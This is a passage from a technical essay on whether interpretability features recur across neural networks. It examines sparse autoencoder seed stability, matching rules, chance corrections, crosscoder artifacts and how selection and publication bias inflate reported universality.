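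If n results all correlate with one another at c, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent results. Suppose a study uses 12 models, four from each of three families, and results correlate at 0.8 within a family and not at all between families. Each family then counts as about 1.2 independent models, and all 12 models count as about 3.5. The 0.8 is invented for this example. The actual correlation for interpretability results is unknown, because the lineage studies measure similarity in outputs and weights, not whether related models share more features. Until it is known, researchers could report results by family or use one model from each.

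How much a relationship between models matters also depends on the claim. If a feature appears in both Llama and a fine-tuned version of it, the feature has survived some further training, but this isn't evidence that training would produce it twice. Shared data is harder to judge because universality is a claim about networks trained on similar tasks, which arguably includes similar data. On that reading, agreement between models trained on the same data would support universality, but it wouldn't show that the feature would form with other data.

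Anthropic trained all 34 models in the induction-head study, with one run per model, and models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Olsson and colleagues also trained a set of small models only on internet books and saw induction heads form in the same way. This result is more informative about universality than the same result from another model trained on the original data would have been.

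When two models are closely related, agreement between them is weaker evidence for universality, but disagreement is stronger evidence against it. Gurnee and colleagues' models differed only in their seeds, so the low number of matching neurons is stronger evidence against universality than it would be between, say, a Llama and a Qwen model.

### When a sensible preference becomes a bias

Researchers have good reason to prefer features that recur across models. Someone who has time to study ten features and wants to learn about language models in general would waste effort on features that exist in only one model. Gurnee and colleagues add that features common to many models are probably more fundamental, and so deserve priority even if most features are not universal.

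Nandan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they switched off the universal neurons in GPT-2 Small, the model's predictions changed substantially, and the neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They report that switching off all the other neurons made little difference. This is surprising, since the others make up over 90 percent of the total, and somebody should try to reproduce it. If it holds, the low share of universal neurons understates their importance to the model.

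A preference for studying recurring features does no harm as long as conclusions are limited to the features that researchers selected. They can fairly say that some neurons for letters of the alphabet recur across seeds, or that induction heads form in many models. Bias arises when someone uses these cases to estimate how often features recur in general, or treats a catalogue of recurring features as a description of everything a network does. Such a catalogue makes networks look more alike than they are because it leaves out whatever is peculiar to one network.

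The reasoning can also become circular. Researchers who assume that important features recur will look for recurring features, find some that seem important, and may then think this confirms the assumption. To test it, they would have to put the same effort into studying features that don't recur. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and data, so a random sample of the neurons that fell below their threshold would be a practical place to start.

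## Whether features that can be named recur more than others

A preference for features that are easy to describe inflates the published recurrence rate only if such features also recur more often. Three studies have the data to check this, because each looked for a counterpart to every feature its method found and tested how easy those features were to describe. Only one of the three compares different networks. The other two retrained a sparse autoencoder on one fixed network, so they show whether the tool finds the same features twice.

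### Retraining the tool on one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their seeds differed.

To find counterparts, they paired the latents one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A latent's encoder vector determines which activations switch it on, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

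By this rule, 42 percent of the latents had a counterpart. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did. Paulo and Belrose added seven more seeds on Pythia and found that about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports 21 percent across three seeds, for a much smaller model trained on clinical data.

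Paulo and Belrose then had a language model write a short description of every latent in two of the SAEs, based on text that activated it. They scored each description by testing whether it helped a language model tell 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One such latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because it was extreme, but it shows that a single SAE can miss features that are easy to describe.

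With only nine seeds, it is hard to say how reliably any one latent comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one SAE as the reference and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. If X is that count, the estimated probability that the latent reappears in a new SAE is

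p̂ = X / 95

A latent that reappeared in 76 of the 95 would therefore get 0.8. The mean was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent unstable.

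The mean of 75 percent is compatible with the earlier 42 percent, because the two teams used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder vectors to match. Both teams found that it made little difference whether the pairing was one to one. The type of SAE made a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used SAEs that keep the 64 strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. When they instead penalised the sum of the strengths, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023, up to 81 percent of latents were stable and under 1 percent unstable, although the reconstructions were worse. More training also improved stability, but about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

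Since the network never changed in either study, these failures to recur aren't direct evidence about universality, but they limit what a comparison between networks can show. If retraining an SAE on the same network recovers only 42 percent of its latents, we can hardly expect two SAEs trained on different networks to agree more than that under the same rule, even if the networks have identical features.

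### Descriptions of stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents of their reference SAE and tested each description on 14 passages. Stable latents were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a description with a perfect score.

Descriptions of unstable latents tend to be about spelling, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents are more often about meaning or grammar, such as phrases that describe characters and their roles in stories. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" occurs in 39 percent of those for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively.

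To test how well descriptions predict stability, the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5 100 descriptions, labelled 0 or 1 according to stability, without telling it what the labels meant. It then labelled 100 new descriptions, half of them from stable latents, and got 88 right. With so few test cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80 to 93 percent. The test also excluded latents of intermediate stability, which would be harder to classify. Still, the result suggests that someone who preferred descriptions of phrases to descriptions of letter strings would pick mostly stable latents without training a second SAE.

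The figure of 4.5 depends on a demanding standard, a perfect score of 14 correct answers out of 14. Gerasimov and colleagues also report that 6,547 stable latents and 1,020 unstable ones scored above 0.7, which takes at least 10 correct answers. If they scored every latent, that is roughly 77 percent of the stable latents and 64 percent of the unstable ones, a ratio of only 1.2. This lower standard is probably too easy, because they seem to have chosen 12 of the 14 passages for high activation, so a model that always answered "yes" would often pass. But the comparison shows that the size of the bias depends heavily on how good a description has to be before researchers accept it.

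### Comparing different networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 vision models that differ in design, training data and training objective. They didn't use SAEs. Instead, they described each model by which images it treats as similar:

1. They gave every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output.
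2. For each model, they made a table S with the similarity of every pair of photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They approximated the table as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers.

Each column of W is a dimension, which serves as a feature here. Every photograph has a weight on each dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. For example, one dimension has high weights for close-ups of food. Each of the 162 models has 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100.

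Mahner and colleagues measured how widely each dimension recurs by pairing the dimensions of every two models one to one, using the squared cosine similarity of their weights. They corrected each similarity for the chance level found by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality score is its average corrected similarity across the other 161 models, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the third step on the same model typically gave an agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions vary a good deal between networks.

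To find out which dimensions could be named, the researchers recruited people online to rate them. The 8,100 dimensions were too many to rate individually, so the researchers grouped similar ones into 1,059 clusters and chose one dimension from each. Raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each chosen dimension and said whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. They answered "neither" for 78 percent of the least universal dimensions and 4 percent of the most universal.

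This is the best evidence of the three that nameable features recur more often across networks, because the networks really differ and people did the rating. The result doesn't depend on one layer, since Mahner and colleagues also found that more universal dimensions were easier to interpret at each of three earlier depths. It also doesn't seem to come from similarities between closely related models, since leaving out models from the same family largely preserved the ranking of models by universality.

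The ratings are less reliable. When the researchers split the raters of a dimension into two random halves, the halves typically chose the same majority label only 57 percent of the time. Raters were most consistent about "neither", but they didn't always separate it clearly from "visual". When the majority chose "visual", 43 percent of the dissenting ratings were "neither". Mahner and colleagues note that dimensions with low universality often capture subtle textures that can look like nothing in particular. Some of the 78 percent may therefore be consistent visual properties that people don't notice in a grid of photographs.

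A check that involved no raters supports part of the result. The researchers predicted each dimension's weights from a language model's numerical representations of the objects' names. The more accurate the prediction, the more universal the dimension tended to be (a correlation of 0.62). Simple image statistics such as brightness and colour showed no such relationship. This confirms that universal dimensions tend to correspond to kinds of object, but it doesn't show whether the others are meaningless or merely hard to put into words.

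### What the naming rates imply for published features

According to the ratings, 22 percent of the least universal dimensions can be named, compared with 96 percent of the most universal. If each group had 100 dimensions, and researchers published every dimension they could name and no others, they would publish 96 universal dimensions and 22 model-specific ones. About 81 percent of the published dimensions would be universal, compared with 50 percent of all dimensions.

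This calculation assumes that the two groups are the same size. If only a quarter of the dimensions were universal, the same naming rates would make them 59 percent of the named dimensions. The ratings can't establish the true proportions because they cover one dimension per cluster, and a dimension that recurs in many models probably belongs to a large cluster that is counted only once. The calculation also leaves out dimensions between the two extremes, where naming rates differ less.

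The table applies the same assumption of equal groups to the SAE results.

| Study and standard for a name | Named, recurring group | Named, non-recurring group | Ratio | Recurring share of named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahner and colleagues, raters saw a common property | 96% | 22% | 4.4 | 81% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, perfect score | – | – | 4.5 | 82% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, score above 0.7 | about 77% | about 64% | 1.2 | 55% |

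The first two ratios are close by coincidence. One concerns people looking at photographs from different networks, and the other concerns a language model's perfect scores for SAEs trained on a single network.

For GPT-2, the actual group sizes are available, and 84 percent of the latents at the two extremes are stable. Among those that are named, the stable share rises to 96 percent under the stricter standard, which has a naming ratio of 4.5, and to about 86 percent with a ratio of 1.2. The stable share can't rise much because it was already high, but the stricter standard cuts the unstable share from 16 percent to 4 percent, so the published descriptions would include few unstable latents.

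These ratios can be used as the reporting ratio k in the general formula if researchers choose at random among the features they can name. If they also prefer features with more interesting descriptions, the total ratio will be higher. In GPT-2, for instance, descriptions containing the word "phrase" were almost eight times as common among stable latents with passable scores as among unstable ones.

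### How much the unnamed features matter

The bias would matter less if the missing features had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching latents off. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and their activations are usually weaker, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. The SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations still hardly changed, and GPT-2's predictions got only slightly worse when they put the altered reconstruction back into the model. Switching off a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. On this evidence, someone who studied only the stable latents would miss little of what affects GPT-2's predictions.

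Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much less of the similarity table the remaining 49 could explain. The correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 across all dimensions and 0.08 within a typical model. The dimensions peculiar to one model therefore explain about as much of its similarity structure as the universal ones do. A catalogue of nameable dimensions would leave out a substantial part of how each network arranges its images.

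The two studies measure importance differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effects on the model's output as well as on the reconstruction. Mahner and colleagues measured only how much of the similarity table a dimension accounts for. In a vision model, the similarities between photographs could depend partly on a texture that the model doesn't use to classify them. A dimension for that texture would be important by the second measure but irrelevant by the first.

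Nandan and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 Small fits this explanation. Like Mahner and colleagues, they compared separately trained networks, but they measured how switching off neurons affected the networks' predictions. Switching off neurons that recurred across networks had a larger effect. However, neurons in a language model may behave differently from dimensions in a vision model.

The number of features may also matter. An SAE with 16,384 latents has room for many rare and minor patterns, such as particular letter strings. A method limited to 50 dimensions has to use each one for something that affects the similarity of many photographs. Minor patterns won't get their own dimensions, so the method may not find a large group of unimportant dimensions.

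Failure to recur also means different things in the two studies. An unstable latent failed to reappear even though the network stayed the same, so the choice of that direction must come from the SAE's training. A model-specific dimension is more likely to be a real peculiarity of its network, because it failed to appear in other networks, while the typical dimension came back fairly reliably when the researchers repeated the calculation on the same network. The low importance of unstable latents therefore doesn't show that features which differ between networks are unimportant.

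The result is limited even for GPT-2, because Gerasimov and colleagues averaged the effect on predictions over ordinary text. A latent active on fewer than one token in 500 could matter a great deal on those tokens and barely change the average. To settle the wider question, researchers could remove the model-specific dimensions from a vision model's activations and measure how its classifications change.

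### Whether a name shows that a feature is real

A defender of current practice might argue that naming is a useful filter, because latents that nobody can describe are often by-products of the SAE and shouldn't be counted in a recurrence rate. If so, published features would recur more often than latents in general because they are more often real.

The experiments on GPT-2 lend this some support, as the latents with poorer descriptions also had less effect. Mahner and colleagues' comparisons with biological vision support it too. They split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half and used each half to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. Predictions from the more universal half were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. The more universal half also better predicted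 activity in the visual cortex of macaques. But people are bound to find it easier to name distinctions they make themselves. The comparison shows that the more universal dimensions are closer to human and monkey vision, but it does not show whether the others are real properties of the networks.

A more serious problem is that researchers can also get good descriptions from networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they used the models as they were before the first training step.

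They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. To score a description, they marked words in a text and asked a language model whether the latent was active on those words. In many settings, random networks scored about as well as trained ones. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect latents with no consistent meaning.

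The text itself may explain why the scores are similar. Most words are rare, and a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find latents that respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks were more tied to single words than those from trained networks, and that they didn't become more abstract in later layers. The scores aren't always similar, however. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones.

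A good description therefore shows that a latent follows some pattern in the input, but not that the network learned that pattern. This weakens the case for filtering latents by whether they can be named, at least when a language model's score is the only test. A researcher who also required features to be abstract would reject many of the latents from random networks, since most respond to individual words.

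Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control and also measured recurrence. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still get high scores for their descriptions, but the share of stable latents, meaning those that recur, fell sharply. Description scores and recurrence were linked in the trained GPT-2, but this link has to be measured in each case, so a good description can't replace a test of recurrence.

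Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show the same thing in trained models by varying the amount of SAE training data. They compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens, all on Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, 2 percent of latents had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE, and with 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Description scores didn't rise consistently with more data, and in several settings the SAEs with less data scored higher. The scores are averages over whole dictionaries, so stable latents could still have better descriptions within each dictionary. But a researcher who judged the SAEs by their descriptions would have missed the fourteenfold change in the share of latents that recur.

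Real features can also fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by building 100 features into artificial data and confining 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 nearly every time, but a typical latent for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was consistent across seeds, as was the region that the unstable latents span in GPT-2, and this consistency matters for the defence of universality. In another artificial test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Features missing from the dictionary can't be named or counted, so even a complete count of latents may be a poor sample of what a network contains.

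Dimensions can also recur without training. Mahner and colleagues ran their analysis on untrained versions of 79 network designs and compared them with one another. The average universality score was 0.22, about the same as the 0.20 for trained models, so the photographs and the network designs were enough to produce shared dimensions. But most of these were not the dimensions that trained models share. When compared with the trained models, the untrained networks scored 0.05, barely above the 0.03 for random noise.

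## Deciding whether two models have the same feature

A recurrence rate also depends on the matching rule. To define this rule, researchers represent each feature numerically, choose a measure of similarity, pair up the features, estimate how similar the pairs would be by chance and set a threshold. Each choice can change the number of shared features found, even if the networks stay the same.

### Comparing directions

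Researchers often compare two SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. This works when both SAEs are trained on the same network, but separately trained networks may use unrelated directions for the same feature, because nothing in training ties a feature to a particular direction.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their seeds, then compared the dictionaries. In the middle layers, at least 99 percent of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. By this measure, the networks had learned almost the same features. But when McCann ran one network's activations through another network's SAE, the reconstruction failed. From the third layer on, the mean scores were below 0, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better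 than guessing the average every time.

McCann then looked for the rotation R that brings the second network's activations, A₂, as close as possible to the first network's activations on the same text, A₁:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

A rotation turns all the activations together and leaves the distances between them unchanged. After this correction, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

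These results are hard to reconcile. If the directions in two networks differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a feature that both have learned should point in unrelated directions in each, and the closest of 4,096 latents would typically have a similarity below 0.2. A similarity above 0.9 is therefore unlikely to reflect what the networks learned. It may come from the SAEs, which McCann trained on about 65,000 tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. If the SAEs started from the same random dictionary, so little training could have left it mostly unchanged.

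A good reconstruction isn't strong evidence of shared features either. In a tiny model that McCann also tested, the SAEs scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Comparing the activity of individual latents is more informative. Before the rotation, a latent's activations on one Pythia model were almost unrelated to its activations on another. Afterwards, the correlation averaged 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15 and 51 percent of latents exceeded 0.5. So the networks share a good deal once aligned, but much less than a reader might infer from the 99 percent figure.

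McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, says the rotation account would be refuted if rotating the activations didn't help for a pair of models with over 10 billion parameters. McCann hasn't tested models of that size.

### Comparing activity

McCann calls decoder similarity the standard measure for comparing models. But Bricken and colleagues compared activations, as did Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Both teams ran two models on the same text and correlated the activations of their latents token by token. Rotation doesn't affect this measure, but the models have to divide text into the same tokens.

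Correlation can overcount shared features because different features may be active on the same inputs, as with Olah and colleagues' detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to scores that compare whole representations. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a detector responds to horses and also to cows at dusk, we can't tell from its activity alone whether it represents only horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents both horses and dimly lit cows.

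Correlation can also undercount shared features. Two latents may respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Their correlation will be modest, even if most people would say they represent the same thing.

### Pairing the latents

Suppose that one model's large dictionary has three latents for base64 and another model's small dictionary has one, as in Bricken and colleagues' example, and that all three resemble the single one. If we match each of the three to its nearest neighbour in the small dictionary, all three count as shared. If each latent can have at most one partner, only one of the three does. If we start from the small dictionary instead, the share of its base64 latents with a match is 100 percent under either rule.

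*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how features change when researchers remove some of a model's weights, applies three pairing rules side by side:

- One-way matching counts a latent if its best match passes the threshold, even if other latents have the same best match.
- Greedy one-to-one matching takes the most similar pair first, then the next, and never reuses a latent.
- Mutual matching counts a pair only if each latent is the other's best match.

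For a given threshold, the first rule's count is always at least as high as the second's, and the second's is always at least as high as the third's.

Paulo and Belrose's one-to-one assignment gives every latent a partner if the dictionaries are equally large, including latents with no real counterpart. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an assignment based on encoder vectors and one based on decoder vectors can agree on a latent's partner even though neither similarity reaches the threshold. Agreement between the two assignments is therefore not enough to show that two latents match.

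The number of candidates also matters. If researchers search every layer of the second model instead of just one, a latent's best match will be at least as good.

### Correcting for chance

Even an unrelated dictionary will contain a fairly good match for a feature if it has enough candidates. Researchers can estimate how good a match to expect by chance using the shuffling correction that Gröger and colleagues developed for whole-layer scores, since the same logic applies to individual features.

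They shuffle one model's inputs 200 times, so that an image might sit beside an unrelated caption, compute the score each time and take the value τ that only about 5 percent of these scores exceed. If s is the real score and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.20.

τ depends heavily on the measure. For scores that use all the distances or variation in a layer, the chance level grows roughly with d/n, where d is the layer's width and n is the number of inputs. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of image and language models, n was 1,024 and d/n went as high as 8. For the overlap between each input's k nearest neighbours, the chance level is only k/(n − 1), or about 1 percent with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

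By this formula, Koepke and colleagues' overlap of 13.5 percent with 1,024 items is about 14 times the chance level, and their overlap of 0.8 percent with 15 million items is about 12,000 times the chance level.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. With centred kernel alignment, a common whole-layer similarity score, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 with Procrustes distance, which measures how well one layer's activations fit another's after rotation, but stayed near 0.85 with nearest-neighbour overlap. These correlations measure how closely similarity follows capability, so they don't show what share of a model's features have counterparts in another model. They also depend on reporting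 the best pair of layers, and Shi and colleagues got different results at fixed layers.

Gröger and colleagues showed that the correction has to cover every step of the analysis. If researchers report the best of many layer pairs, they need to find the best pair again in each shuffle. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the highest still inflates the result. Someone matching latents would likewise have to repeat the pairing and any filtering on the shuffled data.

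### Setting the threshold

Many SAE studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work, so they didn't choose it to suit their results. But using a fixed threshold doesn't make match rates comparable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured the share of latents in a dictionary of 4,096 that had counterparts in larger dictionaries trained on the same model. At 0.7, the share was 72.6 percent for an SAE that allowed 32 active latents at a time and 58.7 percent for one that allowed 128.

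Researchers can check a similarity threshold against some other sign that two latents are the same, such as their effects on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether a latent in a vision model's SAE could be replaced by its match in a second SAE, and 40.5 percent of 2,560 matched pairs passed. The pairs that passed were mostly those above a certain decoder similarity. The researchers left the 2,560 pairs out of their main comparisons because they had used them to design the test and fit their similarity rule.

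Researchers who choose a rule after seeing the results can have many recurrence rates to pick from. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* uses three pairing rules at five thresholds, giving 15 possible rates for one pair of dictionaries. It names mutual matching at 0.7 as the primary rule, on the grounds that mutual matching is the most conservative.

### Filtering features before scoring

Lan and colleagues' study from 2024 shows how much the choice of features can affect a similarity score. They compared SAEs from related language models, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They paired each latent with the one whose activations correlated with it best, and then removed four kinds of pairs:

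- those with a latent that had punctuation, spaces or padding among its five top examples
- those whose top examples had no keyword in common
- those in which several latents shared one partner
- those with a correlation below 0.1

About 20 percent of the pairs typically remained, but 7 percent did in a comparison of two Llama models. Lan and colleagues then measured whether the remaining latents had similar arrangements in both models, using scores that rotation doesn't affect. For one pair of middle layers in the Gemma models, a score for how well the two sets of directions line up was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A score for whether the same latents are close together in both models was 0.195, compared with almost 0 for random pairings.

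The filters had a large effect on some scores. When the team compared two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven other tokens chosen at random left it at 0.73, so the smaller sample can't explain the rise. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, removing shared partners raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues write that they used one-to-one pairs for their main results because most scores were slightly higher that way. They made this choice after seeing the data, though they disclosed it and published the other scores in an appendix.

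Their random pairings don't correct for this, because the random pairs didn't have to pass the same filters. Another control did go through the whole procedure, using SAEs trained on a Pythia model with random weights. Only about 1 percent of pairs survived, and the similarity scores were very low. This is good evidence that the method detects something the models learned. But the difference in survival is smaller than it looks, because even between trained models, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs survived when the team used its own SAEs, which had little training.

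Lan and colleagues claimed only that parts of the feature spaces are similar, and their results support this. The scores give little information about the other 80 percent of pairs, and they don't show that only 20 percent of features recur. Even between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, only about half the pairs were kept, so some discarded latents may well have counterparts that the method can't find. Lan and colleagues note that a latent active on an exclamation mark may carry information about the words before it, which a comparison of top tokens would miss.

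### A comparison across architectures

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) scored every latent instead. They compared Pythia-160M, which uses attention, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state. Both models trained on the same dataset. For each latent in Pythia, the researchers found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia model, a second set of SAEs on the first Pythia model, and random dictionaries.

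| What they compared with Pythia's latents | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity | under 0.196 |

After subtracting 0.196 as the chance level, Pythia's agreement with Mamba is about 92 percent of its agreement with another Pythia model. The matching rule is generous, since it searches about 590,000 latents and lets several match the same one, but Wang and colleagues applied it to the other comparisons too. It favours Mamba slightly, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many candidates. Even so, this result is much better evidence that changing the architecture makes little difference than a set of chosen examples would be.

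However, the average combines very different latents. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Pairs below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A dictionary with more latents for single tokens would therefore have a higher average. They also couldn't identify any feature unique to one architecture, because a complex feature shared by both models could score as low as one that really differed between them.

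Mamba has no attention heads, but it continues repeated patterns by a method similar to induction in transformers. It combines a token with the one before it and retrieves the result later, although it does the combining one position later than expected. A matching rule that required attention heads would have missed this shared algorithm because Mamba implements it with different components.

### Learning one dictionary for two models

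A crosscoder makes it unnecessary to pair latents afterwards. It is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each latent has a single strength on a given input but a separate decoder vector for each model:

x ≈ c + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

y ≈ e + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Here x and y are the two models' activations, c and e are constants, each f is a latent's strength, and each a and b are that latent's decoder vectors for the first and second model. Researchers classify a latent by comparing the lengths of its decoder vectors, for example with ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖). A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 1 means that only the first does.

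Early crosscoders often made shared features look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced this to the training penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation strength by the summed lengths of its two vectors, one for each model. If a feature contributes less to one model, the penalty can shrink that model's vector to zero even though the feature is still present there. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two latents, one for each model, because the penalty is the same either way.

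Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, and it classified 3,176 latents as belonging only to the chat model. To check this classification, they gave each latent a vector for the original model and calculated how much it helped to reconstruct that model's activations. Most of the 3,176 latents had one of the two problems.

To address both problems, they replaced the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active, keeping only the strongest across a batch of text. A split feature then takes up two places within that limit instead of one. This largely removed both problems, and later work such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the same design for this reason.

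### Why crosscoders can favour shared features

A limit on active latents can cause the opposite error. A latent that both models use reduces reconstruction error for both while taking up one slot, but a latent for a single model reduces it for only one. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, it is more likely to learn the shared ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested crosscoders on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. All the crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The researchers knew which concepts were exclusive because they had built the data, but nobody knows this for language models.

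Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report similar evidence from two small language models, an ordinary dense model and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts on each token. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common. But the low similarity is only weak evidence of an error, because they had trained the models separately, and the same feature could point in unrelated directions in the two models.

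They corrected for this by designating some latents as shared in advance, forcing these to use the same vector in both models and penalising them less than the others. Earlier work had set the penalty for shared latents at 0.1 to 0.2 times the penalty for the rest, but they needed about 0.7 times. They counted a latent as shared if it fell between 0.3 and 0.7 on their scale of relative length, a wider range than the 0.4 to 0.6 used by Minder and colleagues. By this definition, the resulting crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents (82 percent), 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. The designated latents had nearly identical vectors in both models, as the design required, but some of the other latents counted as shared had vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

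Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserved some of the dictionary's latents for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially with small dictionaries, but usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that the crosscoder placed in a reserved section, and others matched no concept. The researchers accept this trade-off because they want to find dangerous differences between models, and missing one would be worse than checking a false alarm.

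They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. To test whether a latent was really exclusive to one model, they translated its direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map and steered both models with it. A language model rated how similar the effects were. The effects failed to transfer more often for latents from the reserved sections than for the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. The reserved sections included a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. The standard crosscoder found only one latent of this kind, and it was less exclusive.

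These are plausible examples of features that differ between models, but they don't show how common such features are. Jiralerspong and Bricken set the share of exclusive latents at 5 percent before training, so the size of the reserved sections can't be used to estimate the recurrence rate.

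## Which findings are published and how they are cited

After researchers compare two models, they decide whether to publish the result, and later authors decide which parts of it to cite. Either decision can favour matches over failures to match.

There seems to be no study of how often negative cross-model results go unpublished in interpretability. These are findings that a feature or circuit seen in one network is absent or different in another. The reporting ratio k is therefore unmeasured at this stage. Measuring it would require a list of comparisons that researchers started, like the funding records that made this measurement possible for American survey experiments.

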